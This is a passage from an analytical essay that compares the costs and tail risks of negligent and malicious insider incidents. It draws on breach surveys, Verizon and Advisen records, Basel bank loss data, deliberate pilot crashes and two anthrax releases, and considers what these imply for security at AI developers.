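### Why other surveys give much higher costs

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), for which Ponemon also did the research, puts the average cost of a breach by a malicious insider at $4.92 million. This was the highest average for any cause that year, and more than six times the figure in the DTEX study. Breaches caused by insider error averaged $3.62 million, so malicious ones cost about 36 per cent more.

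Most of the difference between the studies comes from what they count. The DTEX study counts any damage to core data, networks or systems, which gives the average organisation 25 incidents a year. IBM counts only data breaches that exposed at least 2,960 records, where a record is a piece of confidential information, such as one customer's name and card number. A misconfigured laptop would count in the DTEX study but usually not in IBM's. IBM's cost figures include notifying customers, paying for credit monitoring, regulatory fines and lost business.

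IBM also leaves the largest breaches out of its average. The 2025 edition excluded breaches above 113,620 records. The 2026 edition set the limit at 115,380, according to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*. IBM discloses this and warns readers not to use its cost per record to estimate breaches of millions of records. The exclusion makes sense for a study of typical breaches, because one enormous breach could distort the average. But it means that $4.92 million and $3.62 million describe only typical breaches, and the gap between malice and error might be larger, smaller or reversed among the largest ones.

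Counting by records also works poorly for an AI developer. A stolen file of model weights might count as a single record, and IBM would then exclude the theft as too small.

IBM's data give some support to the earlier suggestion that concealment gives malice a heavier tail. Organisations took 194 days on average to identify a malicious insider's breach and 162 days to identify one caused by an insider's error. In the previous section's model of growing harm, that difference would lower a tail exponent of 2 to about 1.7. The effect is modest, and it comes from mid-sized breaches that somebody eventually discovered.

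Another Ponemon study, paid for by the security company OPSWAT, gives a third figure. BetaNews' *Insider breaches hit 61 percent of enterprises* reports that 61 per cent of organisations had suffered file-related breaches by negligent or malicious insiders in the past two years, at an average of $2.7 million each. The study combines the two classes of insider, so it can't be used to compare them. Respondents gave the cost of their incidents in ranges, the highest being "more than $10,000,000". If the researchers calculated the average from these ranges, it depends on the value they assumed for the top one, which is where a catastrophe would fall.

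The DTEX study's $19.5 million is a year's cost of all insider incidents at one organisation, while IBM's $4.92 million is the cost of one breach by a malicious insider. Writers sometimes put these figures side by side as if they measured the same thing. Carrier Management, an insurance publication, gives the IBM figure right after the DTEX one.

### How the costs are estimated

Ponemon's cost figures are estimates by company staff, not numbers from company accounts. For the 2020 edition, interviewers asked staff to mark the direct cost of each activity, such as investigation or containment, on a line between a lower and an upper limit. The limits could be reset during the interview. Staff then gave separate estimates for indirect costs and lost opportunities. The data covered four consecutive weeks, and the researchers scaled the costs up to a full year.

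Scaling up from four weeks works reasonably well for small, frequent incidents. It works badly for rare ones. If an organisation suffers one very large loss in a year, there is only about a one in thirteen chance that it falls within the four weeks. If it does, the method multiplies it by thirteen. (The same edition also describes the costs as covering the past 12 months, so it isn't clear how strictly the researchers applied this.)

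Some of the results are hard to believe. In the 2026 study, organisations with fewer than 500 staff spent an average of $8.9 million a year on insider incidents, or more than $17,800 per employee. According to Ponemon Institute's *2025 Ponemon Insider Threat Report* (2025), the average IT security budget was $2,437 per employee. Small firms may spend more per head than large ones, and the cost of incidents includes downtime and lost revenue, but a sevenfold difference is still large. Organisations with more than 75,000 staff spent $28.4 million, or less than $380 per employee.

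The number of interviews in 2026 is also surprising. Ponemon interviewed 1,075 people at 309 organisations for the 2023 edition, about three or four at each. For 2026 it interviewed 8,750 at 354 organisations, about 25 at each. DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* (2026) reports that the fieldwork took two months, so the researchers must have averaged about 200 interviews every working day.

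Some of the measured cost is spending on security products. In the 2026 study, technology made up 30 per cent of the cost of insider incidents, up from 21 per cent in the 2022 edition. Technology here means the software and hardware used to respond to incidents, including licence fees. Over roughly the same period, insider-risk spending rose from 8.2 per cent of IT security budgets to about 19 per cent. So buying more insider-risk software can raise the measured cost of insider incidents even if the damage does not increase.

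DTEX, which pays for Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks Global Report* (2026), has a commercial interest in its findings. The company sells "behavioral intelligence" and reports that this kind of tool saves organisations $5.1 million a year. Its web page for the study describes the return on insider-risk management as "Now Proven". The evidence is that organisations with a programme believed they had avoided seven incidents worth $8.2 million. That values each avoided incident at about $1.2 million, half as much again as the average incident that happened. Nobody can verify how many incidents a programme prevented by asking the people who run it.

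I think DTEX's interest as sponsor is more likely to have inflated the total than to have shifted the balance between negligence and malice, since it sells protection against both. ObserveIT, which paid for the 2020 edition together with IBM, was also an insider-threat company, and in that edition malicious incidents appeared to cost far more each than negligent ones. The recent emphasis on shadow AI may be an exception, because it gives companies a new reason to monitor ordinary staff.

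Ponemon acknowledges many of the limits itself. The 2020 edition warns that the sample isn't scientific, so that margins of error and confidence intervals can't apply to it. It adds that companies which declined to take part may differ from those that agreed, that the sample probably leans towards companies with mature security programmes, and that respondents may not have answered accurately or truthfully. (The same passage refers to 507 companies when the study had 204, and to "data breach cost", so Ponemon may have copied it from another study.)

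The institute also has a partial defence. It calls its work benchmark research, in which the unit of analysis is the organisation, not the individual. Researchers talk to several people at each organisation and add up the cost of each activity, which should be more reliable than asking one person for a single number. Respondents mark a line instead of stating an exact figure, which protects confidentiality and, Ponemon argues, persuades more companies to respond. The researchers also rejected a few companies whose answers were incomplete or inconsistent.

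That defence doesn't apply to incidents nobody noticed. The 2020 edition covers only incidents "actually detected", and Ponemon considers malicious insiders hard to detect. A careless employee has less reason to hide a mistake than a malicious one has to hide a theft or sabotage, so the surveys probably undercount malicious incidents more than negligent ones. They also leave out harm to the public unless the organisation pays for it.

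### How one or two answers can decide a survey

Even honest answers can give a misleading average when a few losses make up much of the total. Florêncio and Herley begin *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* with surveys of sexual behaviour in which men report three to nine times as many opposite-sex partners as women do. This is impossible if there are equal numbers of men and women. The discrepancy almost disappears when the small number of men who report very many partners are excluded.

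Florêncio and Herley, researchers at Microsoft, show that surveys of cybercrime have the same weakness. If a survey asks 1,000 people about a crime that affects 2 per cent of them, only 20 have a loss to report. If those losses are as concentrated as wealth is in the United States, one of the 20 will account for about half of the estimate. Surveyors then scale the answers up to the whole country, so in a population of 200 million, one respondent who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national total.

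A few wrong answers can greatly inflate a survey's estimate of losses. In a 2006 survey of identity theft by the US Federal Trade Commission, the researchers threw out two answers, one because it didn't describe identity theft and the other because it was inconsistent with the record. Including them would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate, tripling it. Such errors don't cancel out, because nobody can report a loss below zero but there is no limit to how far somebody can overstate one.

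Florêncio and Herley recommend discarding any survey that doesn't reveal how concentrated its losses are. Their simplest test is to divide the mean by the median. The ratio is about 4 for American household wealth, a level at which they think ordinary sampling is inadequate. It was 9.7 for losses reported to the US Internet Crime Complaint Center.

Ponemon's study passes this test. In the 2020 edition, the mean yearly cost per organisation was $11.45 million and the median $10.80 million, a ratio of 1.06. The highest cost at any organisation was $26.99 million, a little over twice the mean. No small group of companies dominated the results, so the exaggeration that worried Florêncio and Herley probably isn't the main problem here.

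The study contains hardly any extreme losses, so it provides almost no evidence about which class of insider causes them. This is partly because each organisation's total combines about 23 incidents, which smooths out the differences between them. But if malicious losses had a tail exponent of 1.5, as in the previous section's example, the worst of the 1,105 malicious incidents in the 2020 edition would typically have cost around $27 million, about as much as the costliest organisation lost to all its incidents in the whole year. Either insider losses are less extreme than that example assumes, or the method missed the most extreme ones. The four-week window and the line with an upper limit make the second explanation plausible.

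A single catastrophe would change the results a great deal. The 354 organisations in the 2026 study had about 2,230 malicious incidents. One more, costing $1 billion, would have raised the average cost of a malicious incident from $742,125 to about $1.19 million, 60 per cent more than that of a negligent one. Two more would have made the total yearly cost of malicious incidents match that of negligent ones, despite there being less than half as many. A billion-dollar mistake would similarly have raised the figures for negligence.

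A survey of this size would rarely include such an incident. If each organisation had a 1 in 10,000 chance of one in a given year, the chance that any of the 354 had suffered one would be about 3.5 per cent. Otherwise, the survey would show roughly what Ponemon found in 2026, whichever kind of insider was more likely to cause the catastrophe.

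## Records of breaches and financial losses

Surveys depend on staff's memories and estimates. Records of individual cases, compiled by investigators, regulators and the firms themselves, are a better guide to what happened, and at least one collection includes losses above $1 billion. But the compilers categorize cases differently, which can affect whether errors or malice look worse.

### Counting breaches

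Verizon, an American telecoms company, has published a yearly count of data breaches since 2008. The count now draws on cases from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and cyber insurers. An incident counts as a breach only if somebody has confirmed that data reached an unauthorised party. Insiders cause almost all the breaches in two of Verizon's categories, "miscellaneous errors" and "privilege misuse" (using legitimate access in ways the employer forbids). The figures below come from Verizon's *2024 DBIR* (2024), *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025) and *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026).

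| Edition | All breaches | Errors | Misuse | Errors per case of misuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 10,626 | 2,671 (25%) | 854 (8%) | 3.1 |
| 2025 | 12,195 | about 1,460 (12%) | about 730 to 850 (6–7%) | 1.7 to 2.0 |
| 2026 | over 22,000 | 1,750 (8%) | 766 (3%) | 2.3 |

(Verizon first put misuse at 6 per cent for 2025 and revised it to 7 per cent a year later. The 2025 numbers of errors and misuse are these shares multiplied by the total that Verizon (2025) announced.)

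Between Verizon's 2025 and 2026 editions, the share of breaches caused by errors fell by a third, while their number rose by about a fifth. The total number of breaches nearly doubled because Verizon took on more contributors and collected more cases in bulk from ransomware gangs and from large extortion and espionage campaigns, nearly all of which are the work of outsiders. Only about 290 of the roughly 10,000 additional breaches were errors. The smaller share therefore doesn't show that staff became more careful.

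The 25 per cent in the 2024 edition is just as hard to interpret. Verizon counted about five times as many error breaches as the year before and attributes part of the rise to new contributors. Ordinary users made 87 per cent of the errors, up from 20 per cent, and more than half of all errors involved sending something to the wrong person. Office workers are unlikely to have become so much more error-prone in a year. A hospital or public agency that must report every misdirected letter can add hundreds of errors to the count when it starts contributing data.

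The 2025 edition also attributes 29 per cent of breaches in Europe, the Middle East and Africa to insiders, but only 1 per cent in Asia and the Pacific. That gap is too large to reflect how staff behave. Differences in reporting rules and in who contributes cases probably explain most of it.

### What the two categories contain

Verizon's table shows roughly two or three negligent incidents for every malicious one, close to Ponemon's figure. However, neither of the table's categories exactly matches negligence or malice.

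Many misuse breaches are committed by people who meant no harm. In the 2026 edition, 60 per cent of misuse breaches with a known motive were for convenience. Verizon's example is an employee who emails company data to a personal account to work from home, which is negligent rather than malicious. Counting 60 per cent of the misuse breaches as negligent gives about 2,210 negligent breaches and 306 malicious ones, so N rises to about seven.

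That correction is shaky. Verizon leaves unknown motives out of its percentages, and insiders' details are often unknown. It had the insider's job role for only 89 of the 766 misuse breaches. Two years earlier, convenience was not among the listed motives, while financial gain stood at 88 per cent and espionage at 46 per cent (a breach can have more than one motive). "Espionage" there included employees who took data to a competitor or used it to start a rival firm, so the figure is weak evidence about foreign agents.

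Counting incidents instead of breaches lowers N, the ratio of errors to misuse, from about 2.3 to about 1.5. The 2026 edition has 1,141 incidents of misuse, of which 766 were breaches, so about a third involved no confirmed disclosure of data. Of the 1,757 error incidents, 1,750 were breaches. An insider who corrupted an AI developer's training data without leaking anything would cause an incident but not a breach.

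Errors that break systems without leaking data hardly appear in either count. Verizon recorded only seven in its 2026 edition, though it notes that many of the year's newsworthy outages were accidents rather than attacks. Its records are therefore a poor source on faulty updates that hit many machines at once.

N also depends on how small an event can be and still count. The 2026 edition analyses 858,440 cases in which monitoring software flagged staff sending company data to outside AI tools. Source code was the most common type of data, and 3.2 per cent of the cases, about 27,000, involved research or technical documents. Few of these would qualify as breaches. Including them would put N in the hundreds, but the average event would be far less dangerous, so the comparison between negligence and malice might not change.

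For an AI developer, the type of data exposed may matter more than the total number of breaches. Personal data featured in 98 per cent of error breaches, typically because somebody sent or published customers' details by mistake. In misuse breaches, 27 per cent involved what Verizon calls "secrets", probably the category closest to unreleased model weights. Secrets were not among the four most common data types in error breaches, so their share there was at most 7 per cent. Applying these shares to all breaches in each category gives about 207 misuse breaches involving secrets and at most 122 error breaches. Deliberate misuse by staff may therefore have exposed secrets more often than mistakes did, although mistakes were more than twice as common overall. These estimates are rough because the percentages leave out breaches where the type of data is unknown, and some of the misuse was for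 convenience.

### Typical size and total size

Counts of breaches ignore severity, which Verizon's early reports tried to include. *2008 Data Breach Investigations Report* (Baker, Hylender and Valentine, 2008) drew on more than 500 forensic investigations over four years. Outsiders were involved in 73 per cent of breaches, business partners in 39 per cent and insiders in 18 per cent, with some breaches involving more than one group. Out-Law News reported that insider breaches were usually more serious, measured by the median number of records exposed. According to TaoSecurity's *Verizon Business Report Speaks Volumes* (2008), the typical outsider breach exposed 30,000 records and the typical insider breach 375,000, more than twelve times as many.

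TaoSecurity's "pseudo risk" score multiplies each group's share of breaches by its median breach size. Insiders score 67,500, outsiders 21,900 and partners about 73,000. The trouble with this score is that it uses medians, so the outsiders' score would have been the same if their largest breach had been a thousand times larger.

Large cases reversed the ranking in a later set of breaches. Verizon's *2010 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2010) covered 141 breaches from 2009, investigated by Verizon or the US Secret Service, that exposed more than 143 million records in total. Outsiders took 98 per cent of the stolen data, so insiders took at most about 3 million records. The average breach exposed about a million records, over thirty times the outsider median from the 2008 edition, so a few very large attacks probably accounted for most of the total. The two editions cover different cases,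 so the change in ranking may not be due to size alone.

These reports compare insiders with outsiders, so they can't show whether careless or malicious insiders cause larger breaches. They do show that the group with the larger typical breach can account for a tiny part of the total. The same could be true of either group of insiders. For example, a typical theft by an employee may be much worse than a typical slip, even if the very worst breaches are slips.

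### Losses in money

Advisen, an American company, collects reports of cyber incidents from news media, regulators, state breach notices and other sources, and records the financial loss where it is public. Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, analysed its records for 2008 to 2020. Four of the categories bear on the question, with losses here in millions of dollars:

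| Category | Cases | Mean loss | Median loss | Total loss | Largest loss (estimated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious data breach | 719 | 24.9 | 0.53 | 17,900 | 3,600 to 4,100 |
| Unintentional disclosure | 175 | 1.5 | 0.12 | 270 | about 120 |
| IT configuration or implementation error | 57 | 18.8 | 0.82 | 1,070 | 150 to 250 |
| IT processing error | 39 | 86.4 | 2.60 | 3,370 | 1,500 to 1,700 |
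| The three kinds of error together | 271 | 17.4 | – | 4,700 | 1,500 to 1,700 |

Whether errors or malicious breaches cost more depends on which errors are counted. On average, a malicious breach costs about 16 times as much as an accidental disclosure of data, but a mistake in processing orders or payments costs three and a half times as much as a malicious breach. Across all three kinds of error, the average is $17.4 million, about 30 per cent less than for a malicious breach. The 39 processing errors make up 14 per cent of the errors and 72 per cent of their cost.

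The estimates of the largest losses come from the skewness and kurtosis that Malavasi and colleagues report. These are averages of the third and fourth powers of each loss's distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations, so the largest losses dominate both. Kurtosis divided by skewness gives a lower limit for the largest distance, and the fourth root of the product of the kurtosis and the number of cases gives an upper limit. For malicious breaches, the limits are 19 and 22 standard deviations. The standard deviation is $187 million, so the largest malicious loss must have been between about $3.6 billion and $4.1 billion.

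As a check, the same method puts the largest loss from unauthorised data collection at about $4.9 billion. This is probably the $5 billion penalty that Facebook agreed to pay the US Federal Trade Commission in 2019.

At least one processing error and at least one malicious breach cost more than $1 billion, the monetary threshold for a catastrophe used here. This is evidence that errors can cause large losses, but it doesn't show which cause is more likely to reach $1 billion, because the comparison depends on one or two cases of each kind. Without the largest processing error, the average loss from errors would fall from $17.4 million to about $11.5 million. By the usual formula, the averages for malicious breaches and for errors each have a standard error of about $7 million, so the $7.6 million gap between them could easily be chance.

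The categories also don't separate insiders from everyone else. Advisen's "malicious breach" covers thefts by "unauthorized internal or external actors", so it includes criminal gangs as well as employees. Processing errors include software bugs and hardware malfunctions, some of which may not involve a careless insider.

Verizon's figures allow a guess at how many of Advisen's 719 malicious breaches were by insiders. In Verizon's 2026 edition, outsiders were behind about 19,700 breaches (88 per cent) and 766 were cases of misuse, so insiders committed about 4 per cent of the deliberate breaches. The same share of the 719 would be about 27, a tenth of the number of errors. The true number could be several times higher or lower, because Advisen gathers its cases differently and over a longer period.

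Only 3,792 of the 132,126 events in Advisen's database, or 2.9 per cent, had both a known loss and enough information about the company to be included in this analysis. A loss is more likely to become public if there is a lawsuit, a fine or a note in a company's accounts. The database would not include an error that an engineer quietly fixed or the theft of a trade secret that the owner chose not to discuss.

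### How heavy the tails are

Malavasi and colleagues also estimated each category's tail exponent with the Hill estimator. The analyst divides each of the largest losses in a category by a threshold just below them and averages the logarithms of the results. The exponent is one divided by that average.

In most categories, the estimated tail exponent was below 0.5. At 0.5, a loss a hundred times larger is only ten times rarer. With exponents this low, the average losses in the table would not converge on a stable value, however many cases Advisen collected.

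Studies that measure breaches in records instead of dollars give similarly low exponents. In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (2010), Maillart and Sornette found an exponent of 0.7 across organisations of different types and sizes. In *The extreme risk of personal data breaches and the erosion of privacy* (2016), Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette estimated that the exponent fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015, and found a ceiling of about 200 million records for a single breach. Exponents for records and dollars aren't interchangeable. Malavasi and colleagues cite work by Ponemon and IBM in which the logarithm of cost rises linearly with the logarithm of records. If cost grew as the 0.75 power of records, for example, an exponent of 0.5 in records would become 0.67 in dollars.

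The crucial question is whether errors and malice have different exponents. Malavasi and colleagues tested something close to this by comparing a single model of loss sizes for all categories with a separate model for each, and couldn't tell statistically which was better. They conclude that the losses are so heavy-tailed that the tails of the categories can't be told apart. This is weak evidence that the exponents are equal, because a test on such erratic data would detect only large differences. The test also covered every category at once, from extortion to card skimming, and didn't directly compare errors with malicious insiders.

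Still, if the exponents really are equal, at about 0.5, frequency matters a great deal. If errors are ten times as common as malicious insider breaches, the floor for malicious insider breaches would have to be 10^(1/0.5), or 100, times as high as the floor for errors for the two to be equally likely to cause a given extreme loss. Among Advisen's cases, the median malicious breach cost about four times as much as the median disclosure and less than the median IT error of either kind. These medians don't suggest a hundredfold difference, though outsiders probably committed most of those malicious breaches.

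If the floors are instead equal, at $100,000, and errors are ten times as common, malicious losses above $1 billion are at least as common as those from errors only if the exponent for malice is lower by at least 0.25. An analyst might well be able to detect such a gap. By the standard error formula in the earlier section, an exponent of 0.5 would have a standard error of about 0.1 with 27 insider cases and 0.03 with 271 errors. The main obstacle is that Advisen's categories don't identify the insiders.

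Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest divided publicly reported American breaches by intent in *Hype and Heavy Tails* (2016). They classed lost or stolen devices and accidental disclosures as negligent, and hacking, card fraud and insider theft as malicious. The malicious class therefore combines insiders with outside hackers. Stolen laptops count as negligence, which makes sense if the thief wanted the laptop and not its data.

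"Hype and Heavy Tails: A Closer Look at Data Breaches" found no increase over a decade in the size or frequency of breaches. The apparent growth came from a heavy-tailed distribution, which occasionally produces an enormous breach without any change in the underlying risk. Breach sizes fit a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. A log-normal can look much like a power law over the range of the data, but it falls off faster at extreme sizes. Two analysts could therefore fit the same past cases equally well and disagree greatly about the chance of a breach a hundred times larger than any so far. This problem affects estimates for breaches caused by error and for those caused by malice.

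*Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, 2019) separates hacking, accidental disclosure and insider breaches. It found that hacking by outsiders was becoming more frequent and more severe. Its median forecast was that hackers would take 0.5 billion records in the United States in the second half of 2018, with a 5 per cent chance of more than 7 billion. The actual total was close to the median. The growth in the worst breaches therefore came from outside attackers, and is little evidence about either negligent or malicious employees. But it does make insiders' mistakes more dangerous, because data that a careless employee leaves exposed is now more likely to be within reach of somebody who wants it.

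### Fraud and errors in banks

Banks have recorded their losses more systematically than most companies, because international rules require large ones to hold capital against operational failures. In 2008 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes those rules, collected losses from more than 100 banks in 17 countries. It published the outcome in *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009). For losses of at least €20,000, the four largest categories by number, plus internal fraud, were:

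| Type of loss | Share of losses by number | Share by amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Execution, delivery and process management | 30.6% | 24.9% |
| External fraud | 26.3% | 8.0% |
| Clients, products and business practices | 18.2% | 52.4% |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | 17.5% | 6.0% |
| Internal fraud | 4.2% | 6.1% |

Internal fraud requires at least one person inside the bank who intended to defraud, steal, or get around the law or company policy. Execution losses come from failures in processing transactions, such as a payment to the wrong account. Comparing the two comes closer to comparing malicious with negligent insiders than anything in the breach data does.

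Execution errors were about seven times as common as internal fraud and cost four times as much in total, although the average fraud cost 1.8 times as much as the average error. If an event's chance of causing a catastrophe rose in proportion to the average loss for its type, a catastrophe would be about four times as likely to come from an error as from fraud.

There is no strong reason to expect that proportion to hold for the largest losses. The averages combine thousands of ordinary losses with a few very large ones, and a fraudster who hides losses for years may produce a different pattern of extreme losses from a clerk who mistypes an amount. The €20,000 threshold also excludes small thefts and errors in unknown proportions. But given the bank figures, the burden of proof is on anyone who thinks that malicious insiders cause the most financial harm.

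More than half of the money, however, falls under "clients, products and business practices". Basel's rules define this category as covering an "unintentional or negligent failure" to meet an obligation to clients, or a fault in the design of a product, but their listed examples include market manipulation, money laundering and breaches of antitrust law, which people seldom commit by accident. These losses often come from staff who break the law for their employer's benefit, with managers who encourage it or look away, so the whole category should not be assigned to either negligence or malice. Doing so would raise negligence's share of all the money lost to 77 per cent, or malice's to 58 per cent.

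An AI developer could have a similar problem. A team that skips a safety test because the company wants to launch on time is not betraying the company and may not be careless either. Definitions of insider threat focus on harm to the organisation, so they don't fit well when the organisation itself is taking the risk.

### What the records leave out

A breach enters Verizon's dataset only if somebody notices it, establishes enough of the details and passes them to a contributor. Outsiders often report errors. Verizon notes that people discover published data when they search for their own name, and that security researchers look for badly configured storage and try to warn the owners. But outsiders are unlikely to notice when an employee secretly copies a file. Verizon recommends reviewing the activity of staff with sensitive access when they leave, and reports that this check has caught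 numerous breaches. Firms that don't make the check presumably have similar breaches that are never recorded.

The most dangerous insiders may be especially scarce in breach records. In Verizon's 2026 edition, only about 1 per cent of misuse breaches, or roughly eight cases, involved more than one kind of actor, such as an employee working with an outsider, but in the Software Engineering Institute's court cases, outsiders had recruited or induced 14 per cent of the insiders. The difference could be due to how each set of cases was selected, or to investigators finding the employee but missing the recruiter. Verizon acknowledges that its data is less likely to include classified breaches than publicly disclosed ones, which would exclude many cases of spying for a state.

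Breach records also omit some employee errors. Verizon suggested in 2024 that criminals may be finding badly configured systems before researchers do. A theft from such a system would be recorded as hacking, and the employee's mistake would not be counted as an error. Verizon doesn't know how often people copy exposed data without telling anyone.

The intent recorded for a breach is often a guess. An engineer who emails source code home might want to finish some work or might be about to start a job at a rival, and the log entry would be the same in both cases. Investigators who have only the log may choose the innocent explanation or leave the motive blank, and a trained spy would make sure that an innocent explanation was available.

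Like the surveys, financial records mostly leave out harm to the public, although Advisen includes fines, penalties and the cost of lawsuits where it can find them. Harm to others may also be misclassified. If an employee sold an AI model's weights and the buyer used them a year later to shut down a chain of hospitals, the records would list the hospitals' losses as an outsider's attack on the health sector. Unless investigators traced the model back to its developer, the records might have no entry for the developer.

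## Case histories from other high-stakes work

Company loss records mostly leave out harm to the public, so they are a poor guide to disasters that kill people. Aviation, biology and nuclear power have all had such disasters, some from deliberate acts by insiders and some from their mistakes. Finance and software have had losses of several billion dollars. Investigators often spend years on these cases, so their causes are usually better understood than those of ordinary breaches. However, only aviation has the data to calculate a reliable rate of disasters, because airlines know roughly how many flights ended safely.

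### Pilots who crash on purpose

In March 2015 the copilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. The usual accident statistics leave those deaths out. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026), for example, counts only "operational accidents", a term that excludes sabotage, terrorism and suicide.

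Insurance Journal (2022) published a Bloomberg analysis that puts deliberate crashes by pilots back in. It lists three between 2013 and 2015, which killed 422 people, and four earlier ones, which killed 389. The earlier four happened in 1982, 1994, 1997 and 1999, so the deaths divide by decade like this:

| Decade | Deaths in crashes attributed to a deliberate act by a pilot | Deaths from other causes on Western-built jets |
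| --- | --- | --- |
| 1981–1990 | 24 | – |
| 1991–2000 | 365 | – |
| 2001–2010 | 0 | 5,005 |
| 2011–2020 | 422 | 1,858 |

The share of deaths caused by deliberate crashes rose from zero to about 19 per cent between the last two decades, partly because flying became safer. If other causes had again killed 5,005 people, as in the earlier decade, the 422 deliberate deaths would have been only 8 per cent of the total. Better engines, warning systems and training cut accidental deaths by 63 per cent but did nothing to stop a pilot who wanted to crash. Deliberate deaths show no clear trend, because one crash can double a decade's total.

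Several of the attributions are also uncertain. Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, which disappeared in 2014 with 239 people aboard, accounts for more than half of the 422. Investigators concluded that somebody had probably diverted it on purpose but did not determine who or why. Bloomberg's source suspected a deliberate act in the China Eastern crash of March 2022, which killed 132. In *800 Lives Lost*, the aviation website AirlineRatings puts the toll of pilot suicide for 2014 to 2025 at about 800, but that total depends on investigators confirming that a pilot deliberately crashed Air India Flight 171 in 2025. Pilot suicide is beyond serious dispute for only 150 of those deaths, all on the Germanwings flight.

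Deliberate crashes are extremely rare. Jenkins and Butterworth (2023), two American specialists in transport security, documented six in more than a billion commercial flights over 40 years, or about one in 170 million. Bloomberg's count of eight, which includes the China Eastern crash, would make the rate one in 125 million. Boeing puts the odds of being on a plane in a fatal accident at about one in 10 million. Fatal accidents are therefore at least 12 to 17 times as common as deliberate crashes, depending on which count is used.

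A deliberate crash usually kills everyone aboard, whereas many people survive accidents. The seven crashes in the table killed 116 people each on average. By comparison, MPR News' *Malicious acts cause more airline deaths than accidents* (2016) reports eight accidental airline crashes in 2015 with 161 deaths, or about 20 each. So a deliberate crash was roughly six times as deadly, which isn't enough to make up for being at least 12 times rarer. (The same article gives 374 deaths from malicious acts that year, but 224 of those were on a Russian airliner that a bomb destroyed over Egypt.)

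The 1,858 deaths from other causes include deaths from mechanical failure as well as crew error. Crew error would need to explain only 23 per cent of these deaths to match the 422 deliberate ones. Investigators commonly find that crews contributed to at least half of fatal accidents, so pilots' mistakes probably killed about twice as many people as deliberate acts. The worst single case, at Tenerife in 1977, was also a mistake. A KLM captain began to take off without clearance and hit another jumbo jet on the runway, killing 583 people.

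Aviation supports the worry that screening can't stop the most dangerous insiders. Surveys have found that 4 to 8 per cent of airline pilots have contemplated suicide, about the same as other people. Almost none of them will ever crash a plane. A panel advising the US aviation regulator found "no convincing evidence" that screening for suicidal tendencies would prevent another crash like Germanwings. Airlines had fitted strong locks to cockpit doors to keep hijackers out, and the Germanwings copilot used one to lock out the captain. European regulators then recommended having two people in the cockpit at all times, but the China Eastern jet had three pilots in its cockpit.

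### Two releases of anthrax

Biology has a closer comparison, because its best-known deliberate and accidental releases involved the same bacterium. In autumn 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two US senators. Twenty-two people developed anthrax and five died. In 2010 the US Justice Department closed the case, concluding that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland, had acted alone. Ivins had died of an overdose in 2008, before any trial.

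The FBI had asked the National Academies to check its science. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) confirmed that the spores were of the Ames strain, which American researchers had shared with laboratories around the world, but concluded that the science alone couldn't establish where the spores came from. The FBI had traced them to a flask called RMR-1029 at Ivins's institute, partly because the flask and the letters had some of the same mutations. The Council found the genetic results consistent with that origin but not proof of it, because the same mutations might have arisen separately, a possibility the FBI hadn't rigorously explored. The flask also couldn't have been the immediate source, since someone would have had to grow and purify more spores from it.

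The Council did not examine the ordinary police evidence and took no view on anyone's guilt. The Justice Department replied that it had relied on the whole investigation and still named Ivins as the perpetrator. The reply is reasonable, but no court tested the rest of the evidence. Even if the FBI had the wrong person, the culprit was probably an insider somewhere, or had help from one, because few people could obtain the strain.

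Even if Ivins sent the letters, experts disagree about how to classify the attack. Bunn and Sagan, in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, discuss it in a chapter on insiders who aren't consciously malicious. They suggest that he wanted to revive interest in the anthrax threat and in his own work, and may not have meant to hurt anyone. They argue that he could have killed many more people had he tried. By the definition used here, mailing anthrax is malicious even if the sender meant no harm, because it is a deliberate misuse of access.

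Anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk for several hours in 1979 because workers had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and nobody replaced it. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths, while witnesses put the toll at about 105. The true number is unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979*, showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the plant, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak, and that livestock had died further along the same line.

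By the official figures, the anthrax leak caused by the forgotten filter killed 13 times as many people as the letters. The leak also passes SB 53's threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, while the letters fall short even if all 22 cases count as serious injuries. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former senior official in the Soviet weapons programme, told PBS Frontline that the death toll could have reached the hundreds of thousands if the wind had blown towards the city. That is one man's guess, but the wind's direction clearly mattered a great deal, and it had nothing to do with carelessness or malice.

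The difference in scale comes mostly from the amount of anthrax. The plant produced it in bulk for weapons, while the letters held only a little. A careless worker could kill dozens of people only because a government had deliberately made something so dangerous, in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention.

### Laboratory accidents against laboratory malice

Anthrax rarely passes from one person to another, but one infection with a contagious virus can grow into a pandemic. In 2014 the US government paused funding for some "gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen more contagious or more deadly. The National Institutes of Health then commissioned a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks of such work on influenza and coronaviruses, and the assessment directly compared accidents with malice. Gryphon summarised its findings for the National Science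 Advisory Board for Biosecurity in the board's *Results of the Risk and Benefit Assessments of Gain-of-Function Studies* (2016).

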